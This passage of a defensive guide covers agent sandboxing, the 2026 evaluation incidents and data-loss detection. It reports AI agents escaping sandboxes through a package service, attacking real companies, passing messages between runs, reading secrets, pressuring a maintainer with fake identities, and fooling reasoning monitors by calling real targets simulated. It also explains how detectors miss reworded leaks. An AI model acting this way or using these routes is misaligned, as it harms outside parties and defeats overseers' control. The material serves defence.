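| Claude Code, on the user's machine | Sandbox off; once on, an empty list | The web-fetching tool, hooks and MCP servers |
| Claude Code, in the cloud | A broad preset list | Connectors to other services, which run through Anthropic's servers |
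| Codex, on the user's machine | No network | The web search tool, which has its own setting |
| Codex, in the cloud | No internet | Setup scripts |
| Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on, with a recommended list | MCP servers and setup steps |

MCP servers are add-on programs that connect an agent to other tools, and hooks are scripts that run automatically at set points. Both can send data, so a company that relies on a list of approved destinations for shell commands controls only some of the ways data can leave. Running the entire agent inside a container or virtual machine covers most of the others on the user's own machine.

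Some settings appear to restrict traffic when they don't. Codex has separate switches for network access and for the proxy that restricts it. If network access is on and the proxy is off, commands have unrestricted access, whatever domain rules the user has written. In GitHub's agent workflows, the agent can connect anywhere if someone disables the firewall, even though the list of allowed domains is still used to remove suspicious links from text.

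Claude Code's sandbox can fail to restrict traffic in several ways that users may not expect. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. If a user substitutes a custom proxy, the built-in domain lists no longer apply to the traffic that proxy handles. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. Administrators can change the first and last of these defaults if they know about them.

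Failures that users notice can also lead them to weaken the sandbox. Docker and most database drivers don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. The documented fix is to exclude the affected commands, which then run with the user's full access and no network limits. Each exclusion is reasonable on its own, but a developer who adds one for every broken tool will gradually remove the sandbox's protection.

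Operators can find these gaps by testing the barrier from the agent's side. In the InsiderLLM guide's test, a Linux service setting that is supposed to cut off the network let everything through for services run under an ordinary user's account, even though the configuration looked correct. A useful test is to have the agent try to contact one approved host and one unapproved host, and check that only the first connection succeeds. In Claude Code, the agent has to run the test itself, because a command that the user types at the prompt usually runs outside the sandbox.

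## Testing the boundary: the incidents of 2026

A test with one approved host and one unapproved host can show that a boundary is switched on, but not whether it would hold against an agent looking for a way out. In 2026, three organisations learned how their boundaries held up while measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. OpenAI's agents got out through a service the company had approved. Anthropic's used an internet connection that nobody knew was open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on.

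These tests were unusually harsh. The evaluators had disabled the filters that stop released models from carrying out cyber-attacks, because they wanted to measure the models' full ability, and the assigned task was to break into something. The proportion of runs that went wrong is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. But the incidents are still good evidence about boundaries, because an agent that fixes bugs may run behind the same kinds of package mirror, firewall and contractor's server.

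### OpenAI: out through the package service

OpenAI ran each evaluation run in a separate container, a kind of sandbox, with no direct internet connection. Some tasks needed software packages, so OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package service, for agents to use instead of public registries. The "payments" agent in the previous section had much the same setup.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the package service had its own connection to the outside, and flaws in its software let agents make it send requests that their containers could not send directly. The report gives this timeline:

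| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a task it cannot finish offline tries to reach the internet through the package service, and fails |
| 26 May | Agents succeed; around this time, an internal team sees some of the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside the research network; responders trace it to a security evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
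| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents knocks the package service offline; responders find that agents have had administrator access, rebuild the service and block the known flaws |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion; OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
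| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual identity-related requests linked to the package service; OpenAI begins stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and informs Hugging Face |

The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first successful connection, but people at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem much sooner. In June, the responders correctly worked out that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. They had the information they needed to stop the run, but it continued. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the messages at the time.

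The July repair shows that passing a test doesn't prove a boundary is secure. On 6 July, after the rebuild, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the package service and failed each time. An engineer running the same test that afternoon would have concluded that the boundary was sealed, but about 35 hours later agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about but left the service in place, with its outside connection and a large amount of complicated software.

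The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not from their traffic to Hugging Face. In the few hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the company's secret store.

Unsolved tasks gave the agents a reason to keep testing the boundary. The evaluation contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. If an agent keeps working on a task it can't solve in the intended way, attacking the boundary may be its only remaining option.

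OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment and narrowed outbound access across its research clusters. It bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, where "transitive" means through another service. These workloads now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, automatic tests of the controls, and alerts for unusual transfers and volumes.

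### Anthropic: a connection nobody had checked

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search and had found three incidents by the second.

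All three involved environments from Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations for AI developers. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was live, so Claude didn't need to defeat any control to get out. The three incidents covered six runs:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
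- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. It stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these runs took place in April. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two victims, and neither had noticed anything.

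The first search missed a fourth incident, which took place in January. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It was in a further set of transcripts, from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the setup prevented it from quitting. The model then broke into a real system, and the run ended only when its computing budget ran out.

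Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is reassuring, but searching transcripts was a slow way to learn which environments had a live connection. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. Doing so would probably have identified those environments sooner.

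Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had depended mostly on one safeguard, which was setting up each test environment correctly. Since April, a company-wide effort had set Anthropic's own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, but it missed evaluations, especially those run on other companies' machines.

Anthropic has since built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched recent internal evaluations for similar problems. It found no model that had broken out of its sandbox tooling, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

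Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, adds some milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits in its page-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact, though some involved US government websites. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a blunt remedy, but a list of approved sites would not have prevented the form submission if that site had been on the list.

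### AISI: access left on deliberately

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of seven models over 122 runs in July 2026. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI kept them in virtual machines, isolated from the rest of its infrastructure, and gave them open internet access so they could download tools.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented it.

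The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

This was a fault of scope, meaning that the rules permitted more than the task required. The agents needed to download some tools, but the rules let them send anything to anyone. At OpenAI, by contrast, isolation failed, because an agent reached something that the rules forbade. AISI's sandbox worked as designed, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. A test of its isolation would have found no fault, because the open connection was part of the design.

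A list of approved hosts would have stopped the traffic through Tor. It might not have stopped the malicious code, because the agent submitted that through GitHub, which is also a common place to download tools. To block it, AISI would probably have had to allow downloads from GitHub but refuse submissions and new accounts. AISI also did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope, but AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in runs where the prompt was correct.

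A later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to doubt that clearer instructions would have been enough. The researchers reran the situation in simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. AISI (2026) concludes that an evaluation environment must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

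AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during runs, and redesigned its evaluations, and that it was resuming most of them. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing.

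Most of the evidence on all three incidents comes from the organisations that ran the evaluations. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have assessed the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI says the two organisations will publish their own report. An agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, gives METR access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. AISI also planned a review by METR.

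### What to do before a run

The three organisations' remedies overlap enough to form a single procedure, and most of it would suit an ordinary company's agents too. The procedure is voluntary for now. Anthropic has asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements but hopes shared practice could later inform formal standards.

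The first step is to verify that the sandbox is isolated. Anthropic's practices call for a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's own service, and for a check of that configuration before every evaluation. The check should include real attempts to connect to the outside, because Anthropic and Irregular were both mistaken about the configuration. Testers should make these attempts from every machine the agent might come to control. In Anthropic's incidents, the machines Claude accessed during the exercise had live internet connections, which a test from the agent's own starting point could have missed.

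The tester has to run the same check on each service that the agent can use. For a package service, this means finding out what the service can contact and whether the agent can choose the destination. The tester also has to repeat the check after installation because, as OpenAI observes, gaps often arise from several unrelated changes over days or weeks.

A fixed set of checks would probably have found Anthropic's open connection, but it would not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service. Finding those requires something closer to a real attacker. Anthropic wants partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model should have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

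Anthropic recommends doing this at length, since an evaluation can involve thousands of runs and a single escape is enough to cause harm. The method depends on the model trying hard and reporting honestly. A model that wanted to escape might not report a way out, so it makes sense to have a different model or a human team probe the sandbox too.

Testers should also confirm that the agent can complete its task by the intended route. This matters for security because all three organisations had agents that went outside their limits after the intended route failed or appeared not to exist. An ordinary coding agent could be in the same position if its instructions require a package that the mirror doesn't carry.

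Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, the model may explain away evidence that it has reached real systems. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, warns in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and the AISI replay supports that warning.

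Finally, the environment should contain nothing from earlier runs, because a boundary that stops any single agent may still fail if agents can build on what earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that previous agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. At AISI, one agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them.

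### What to do during a run

A second layer of control helps only if it can still work when the first one fails. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from reaching the internet directly, and the agent then went through the package service, which had its own connection. Another firewall in front of the containers would have made no difference if it also allowed traffic to that service. A firewall between the package service and the internet, allowing connections only to the registries the service copies from, would have blocked the agent from most of the internet. The registries would remain a risk because strangers can have accounts there.

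The workload must not be able to alter the controls either. OpenAI is putting separate limits in the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, and adding measures to stop a compromised service from opening new outbound paths. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. OpenAI had given many workloads the same password for the package service, which made it easier for agents in separate runs to exchange messages.

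Alerts on network activity have the best record in these incidents, though from only one case. AISI's was the only incident discovered through outgoing traffic, and it lasted three days. OpenAI took 11 days to notice the second period of internet access, and Anthropic took months. In a sealed environment, the rule can be as simple as raising an alarm on any successful connection to an unapproved address. Refused attempts also deserve attention, especially when an agent tries one route after another.

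Another advantage of network records is that the model's explanations don't affect them. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its environment was a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. A firewall log would have recorded a connection to a public package registry whatever the model wrote. Anthropic's monitors that block actions during a run did catch the behaviour reliably, so network alerts supplement such monitors rather than replace them.

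Somebody also needs the authority to stop the run and a rule for when to use it. OpenAI's responders had an alert and a correct explanation on 27 June, but the run continued. Under its new rule for severe alerts, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the activity being detected, and is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody responds.

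Even so, an hour could pass between detection and the pause. That would be about as fast as AISI's response in July and much faster than OpenAI's on 19 July, but agents can do a lot of damage in an hour. For a connection that should never exist, software can cut off access immediately and let people decide later whether to restore it. *Securing AI testing environments* also advises operators to rehearse an emergency shutdown. And the agent should have a working way to give up, which the model in Anthropic's fourth incident lacked.

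### Testing the "payments" agent

For the coding agent that works on "payments", with its proxy, package mirror and repository gateway, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Result if the boundary works | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Contact an outside server from the sandbox | The connection fails and the log records it | A direct route is open |
| Contact the same server from the mirror and from the gateway | The firewall beyond them refuses | An agent that took over either one would have the internet |
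| Ask the mirror for something that isn't a package | The mirror refuses | The mirror can carry messages or relay requests |
| Leave a harmless marker in every place the agent can write, then start a new run | The marker is gone, except on the agent's branch | One run can pass material to the next |
| Switch off the proxy | The agent loses all network access | Traffic can bypass the proxy |
| Make a forbidden connection without warning the staff | The person on call receives an alert in the agreed time | The company keeps logs that nobody watches |
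| Order a shutdown as a drill | Every copy of the agent stops and its credentials no longer work | Staff lack the tools or the authority |

Software can run the first four tests in a few minutes before each job. The other three interrupt people or services, so the company might schedule them about once a month. It should repeat the supervised escape attempt whenever it changes the mirror's software, the network rules or the model. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models' abilities grew.

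## Inspecting the content of what is sent

To stop the "payments" agent from pushing a file of customer details to its own branch, some component on the path has to read the file. Companies do this with data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing content for sensitive data and blocks or reports what it finds. Vendors designed much of this software for employees' emails and files, and its methods vary widely in how well they suit agents.

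### How the software recognises sensitive content

The simplest method is to look for text with a known format. A payment card number, for example, ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits. A random string of digits of the right length still passes that check about one time in ten, so an order number can trigger a false alarm. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes how Purview, the company's DLP product, handles this. A number that fits the pattern and passes the check is a low-confidence match, or a high-confidence match if an expiry date or a card-related keyword appears within 300 characters.

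Exact matching looks for the company's own records rather than any text in the right format. The company hashes each value in a table of customers, turning it into a code that is hard to reverse, and uploads only the codes. The DLP software then hashes the values it finds in a message and checks whether those codes are in the table. According to Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types*, the table can hold up to 100 million rows. The search must start from a field with a recognisable format, such as a social security number, and then looks nearby for supporting details such as a surname. This means a message that names a customer and describes their debts but leaves out the number does not trigger the lookup.

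Documents without a fixed format need a different method, called fingerprinting. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, published an algorithm for it in 2003, which a widely used plagiarism detector adopted:

1. Remove spaces, punctuation and capital letters.
2. List every overlapping fragment of *k* characters.
3. Hash each fragment to a number.
4. Slide a window along the list, *w* numbers at a time, and keep the smallest number in each window (the rightmost one if there is a tie). The numbers kept are the fingerprint.

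Suppose a confidential note reads "X slips to May", with *k* = 5 and *w* = 4. The hash values here are made up:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cleaned text | xslipstomay |
| Fragments | xslip, slips, lipst, ipsto, pstom, stoma, tomay |
| Hashes | 41, 17, 63, 28, 90, 35, 52 |
| Smallest in each window | 17, 17, 28, 28 |
| Fingerprint | 17, 28 |

If an agent then sends "The launch slips to May", its message contains six of the seven fragments. The same steps produce 17 and 28 again, and the software reports a match. Any shared run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, which is eight here, is certain to match because it fills a whole window in both texts. The software ignores shared runs shorter than *k*, so common words don't cause alarms. A wider window saves storage but lengthens the shortest copy that the software is sure to catch. The software would miss a paraphrase such as "Project X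 will finish a month late", which gives away the same secret but shares no fragment with the note.

Purview applies fingerprinting to standard forms. In the example in Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting*, a company uploads a blank patent form, and Purview then flags outgoing documents that contain the form's wording. An administrator can set how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%. The feature doesn't work on password-protected files or files that contain only images. It also doesn't recognise the answers filled in on a form, so it wouldn't flag a message in which an agent had copied out only the inventor's description.

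Trained classifiers learn from examples to mark names, addresses and other personal details in ordinary prose. They can find names that are not in any table, but they make more mistakes than checksums do.

A DLP rule can act on a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", that a person or a program has given a file, instead of reading the file's text. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" even though no rule for Copilot refers to that label. Labels have an advantage when a model rewrites text, because the new file can inherit them. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among their sources. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, found this when a generated report was labelled without any action on his part.

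The last method is to plant a marker in the data, such as an invented customer whom no legitimate message would mention. An alarm triggered by that name almost certainly indicates a real leak. But the marker only reveals leaks that include it, so this method will probably catch someone copying the whole table but probably miss an agent quoting one record.

### Ten leaks among 100,000 messages

Leaks are rare, which makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose a company sends 100,000 messages a day and 10 of them are leaks. Its DLP software detects 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages.

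- True alerts: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False alerts: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Reviewers would have to open about 112 alerts to find each leak. At two minutes per alert, checking every alert would take about 34 hours of work each day. If the software automatically blocked the messages it flagged instead, it would stop about 1,000 legitimate messages each day to prevent nine leaks.

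A better detection rate barely helps, since catching every leak would add only one true alert. The company gains much more by inspecting less traffic or looking for fewer things. In the table below, the narrower traffic is the 2,000 messages a day that agents with access to customer data send to outsiders. The narrower protected set is the customer table, which is checked by exact matching with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The number of leaks each setup could catch is an assumption.

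| Setup | Leaks within reach | Leaks caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, anything sensitive | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Narrower traffic | 8 | 7.2 | 20 | 27% |
| Narrower protected set | 6 | 5.4 | 10 | 35% |
| Both | 5 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 96% |

With both limits in place, the company gets about five alerts a day and nearly all of them are real, but it misses more than half of the leaks. Because so few alerts are false, the company could reasonably block flagged messages automatically, but a day without alerts would not show that nothing had leaked.

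A false alarm does much less harm if the filter replaces sensitive values instead of blocking the whole request. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that inspects prompts before they go to outside model providers. Depending on the use, its gateway can block a prompt, remove the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the reply. Substitution depends on the reply coming back through the gateway, so it would not work for an email to a manager.

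### Measured detection rates

Published accuracy figures can make a detector look more usable than it would be in an office. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested several detectors on 1,000 segments of agent traffic. Their best combination, which used planted markers, patterns and a language model as a judge, caught 93.4% of leaks, and 95% of its alerts were correct. But it raised false alarms on 4.8% of harmless segments, and judging by these figures, about half of the test segments were leaks. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, the company with 100,000 messages would get about 4,800 false alerts a day alongside nine real ones.

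In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) took a classifier that OpenAI released for finding personal data and tested it on 32 sets of text that OpenAI had not chosen. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) measured how well pattern matching and name recognition found protected details in the traffic of multi-agent systems.

| Detector and material | Sensitive items found | False alarms |
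|---|---|---|
| El Yagoubi and colleagues: markers and patterns | 18% | 0.2% of harmless segments |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues: the same, plus a model as judge | 93.4% | 4.8% of harmless segments |
| Uppala: OpenAI's classifier, medical text | 82% | 68% of flags wrong |
| Uppala: OpenAI's classifier, English financial text | 49% | 36% of flags wrong |
| Ogundoyin and Ikram: identifiers with a fixed format | 65% | Not given by type |
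| Ogundoyin and Ikram: diagnoses, legal strategy and similar | 36% | Not given by type |

The two kinds of false-alarm figure are not comparable, because the share of flags that are wrong depends on how much sensitive material the text contains. That share would be far higher in ordinary office mail. Uppala's scoring also counts a flag as wrong if it covers slightly too much or too little text.

The classifier did best on email addresses and phone numbers and much worse on people's names. It outperformed Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for the same job, on every set of personal data where Uppala compared the two. It found almost no names in Ukrainian and Farsi news text, so a company that works in several languages would need to test it in each one.

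Tuning can fix particular gaps. When Ogundoyin and Ikram added a recogniser for local phone numbers, detection of those numbers rose from 20% to 99%. Across all types of data, the full round of tuning raised detection only from 63% to 67%, because most of the data still missed had no format to recognise.

Passwords and access keys are among the easier things to detect, but detection can still depend on the surrounding text. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested three credential scanners on the same files. One scanner found 67% of credentials when each was alone in a file, 100% when several appeared together, and 83% in a realistic settings file. The other two scanners' results barely changed between arrangements.

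### When an agent is the sender

An employee who leaks a document by mistake usually attaches the document itself, but an agent's job is to summarise, translate or merge documents, so the information it leaks is often reworded. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' data, 82% of the detected leaks restated the information in ways that neither a marker nor a pattern could catch, which is why the judge model made such a large difference to their results.

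Judging meaning is difficult because restatements vary in how much they reveal. Ogundoyin and Ikram had a model rewrite sensitive phrases to make them safe. When it changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "a pending legal matter", their detector still scored the result as a disclosure. A lawyer might agree, but a colleague arranging a meeting might consider the new wording discreet, and no detector setting will suit both.

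General safety filters cannot replace a detector built to catch sensitive information. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) tested two such filters, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, on answers that revealed sensitive information through their meaning. The filters scored 0.01 and 0.17, where 1 is perfect.

Agents can also combine facts that are harmless on their own. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for cases where someone could work out a protected detail from messages that did not disclose it, or by pooling what two agents had received. They found no confirmed case in 179,098 checks. Their scenarios may have been too simple to produce one, but the result suggests that plain disclosure is the more pressing problem.

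The channel an agent uses to send data matters as much as the wording. Purview's exact matching covers email, Teams chat, file storage and employees' devices, among other Microsoft services, but a tool call that an agent makes from a supplier's cloud may pass through none of these. Coverage is still incomplete even within Microsoft's own products. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that a control to keep these files and emails out of answers from Cowork, a Microsoft agent, was still only planned in early December, with release estimated for January 2027.

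Inspecting tool calls may not be enough either. Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector found 85% of fixed-format identifiers in messages between agents but only 39% of those in tool inputs. A likely reason is that a tool input often holds a bare value, without the surrounding sentence that helps a detector recognise it.

Finally, a message can contain sensitive data without being a leak. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) cites measurements by Cyberhaven, a data-security company, in which 34.8% of the data that employees put into AI tools was sensitive. If a third of ordinary traffic is sensitive, an alarm triggered by sensitive content is weak evidence of a leak. The software also needs to check whether the recipient is allowed to have the data.

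Ogundoyin and Ikram tested this by adding the recipient's permissions to their filter. It let through 94% of the disclosures that the rules allowed, compared with 35% for Presidio, which removes whatever it detects. Only 10 of the 405 test scenarios contained permitted disclosures, so the 94% is a rough figure. The filter also leaked slightly less, with 29% of protected items reaching someone who should not have had them, compared with 35.5% for Presidio. In 95.5% of the filter's leaks, it had not detected the item, so better rules about recipients would not have prevented them.

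### The Copilot label fault

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that their owners had labelled confidential, although their employers had DLP policies meant to prevent it. Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January. Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes the notice to administrators in which Microsoft acknowledged that the labels and a policy were in place. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft said a code error let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The inbox was unaffected, but sent emails often quote the messages they reply to.

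Microsoft told the BBC that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" and that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. GMX, a web portal that carried the statement, reported that the company fixed the fault with a configuration update for business customers worldwide. On this account, no data reached an outsider. The users who got the summaries had written the emails themselves.

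The statement also shows why the fault was hard for customers to notice. The policy settings had not changed, so an administrator who checked them in January would have found nothing wrong. But a policy works only where code applies it, and the code did not apply these policies in two folders. Better detection would not have helped, because the emails already carried the correct label.

The payments company's gateway blocks a prompt if a check cannot finish. This protects against a check that crashes, but not one that never starts. An administrator could find a gap like Copilot's by putting a harmless labelled email in every folder, asking Copilot about each one, and repeating the test after updates. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging the results of DLP scans because a change in the results can reveal that an update has switched off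 a filter.

Such a test can give a misleading result if it is run too soon after a policy is set up. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, tried new Purview controls, including one that stops Copilot from using external email, and found that they took a long time to take effect. The test should also cover citations, file titles and files uploaded with a prompt, as well as the answer itself, because these could still reveal protected material in Bertram's trial of a working policy.

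### Where a content check is worth having

Content inspection is most useful against accidents. The agent in Anthropic's log that uploaded an engineer's access token had no reason to disguise it, so a scanner on that path would have had a good chance of recognising it. The same is true of customer records that an agent copies whole.

For "payments", the company could add a check at the repository gateway, which can read the contents of each push. The check would look for credentials, exact matches with the customer table and one or two invented customers. Bug fixes rarely contain any of these, so false alarms should be few and the gateway can refuse the push instead of just reporting it. The check would still miss a code comment that describes a customer's problem in the agent's own words.

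This kind of check is much less useful for the office assistant. The assistant's job is to summarise private emails, so a detector that recognises their meaning would flag nearly every summary, including those the manager should receive. Some release checkers compare a summary with its source emails, which can show what the summary reveals but not whether the manager is allowed to know it.

Content inspection is least reliable against an attacker or an agent trying to get data out. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse* notes that rewording easily defeats rules based on fixed patterns, while models that classify text by meaning raise more false alarms. A determined sender can also learn what the detector catches from each blocked attempt. A limit on how much an agent can send avoids this weakness because it applies whatever the data contains.

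## Limiting how much can leave

Software can measure how much data an agent sends even when it can't determine what a message reveals. Metering means capping the amount of outgoing data and blocking anything above the cap.

### Measuring a leak in bits

If a channel can carry N distinguishable messages, each use conveys at most log₂ N bits. Suppose the office assistant can answer a meeting invitation only by picking one of eight time slots. Its answer reveals at most three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), however much confidential mail it has read. If it can also stay silent, there are nine outcomes and the limit rises to about 3.2 bits. Restricting a model to yes or no caps each answer at one bit.

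Bits add up quickly over repeated messages. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions, in which 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one object among a million.

Counting bytes can miss some of the information that leaves. A request for a public web page contains no secret text, but if the agent chose that page from 1,024 possibilities, the choice can reveal up to 10 bits to the site's owner. OpenAI's check on web addresses still allows this small leak. Twenty-six such choices could carry a 256-bit encryption key, so an overseer may need to cap the number of requests as well as their size.

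Bits do not measure harm either. Whether a company is about to be sold is one bit.

### A terabyte and a key

Suppose an overseer caps all outbound traffic at 10 gigabytes a day, or about 116 kilobytes a second:

| What a thief wants | Size | Time to leave under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a large AI model | 1 terabyte | 100 days |
| A table of 100,000 customers | 100 megabytes | 14 minutes |
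| One long email | 10 kilobytes | Under a tenth of a second |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Under a thousandth of a second |

To make the key take 100 days to leave too, the overseer would have to lower the cap to about 2.6 bits a day, which is too low for any agent to do useful work.

Metering therefore protects data that is much larger than the agent's normal output and of little use in pieces. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are a good example. Customer records fit less well, because each leaked record does harm on its own. Passwords and keys don't fit at all. The 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July 2026 would total about 31 kilobytes if each were the size of the key in the table.

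Even for weights, the 100 days is optimistic. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model about 16-fold with little loss of performance. The same compression would cut the 100 days to just over six.

The delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to notice the theft. If nobody is watching the traffic, a cap only postpones the loss. In Brown and colleagues' simple model, defenders have a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 2%, a 100-day theft succeeds about 13% of the time and a six-day theft about 88% of the time.

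### Covert channels and the confinement problem

Security engineers accepted long ago that they could only slow some leaks, not stop them. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on confidential data while ensuring that it cannot pass the data to anyone else. Even if its files and messages are blocked, the program can leak data through what Lampson called covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, it can make the machine busy or idle in a pattern that a second program reads by timing its own work.

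Closing every such channel would prevent programs from sharing a processor, a disk or a clock. The US Department of Defense's evaluation criteria of the 1980s, known as the Orange Book, instead required developers seeking the higher security ratings to search for covert channels and estimate the maximum capacity of each. The guidance treated more than 100 bits per second as high and less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It acknowledged that removing every channel above one bit per second might make a system too slow, and recommended being able to audit the use of those that remained.

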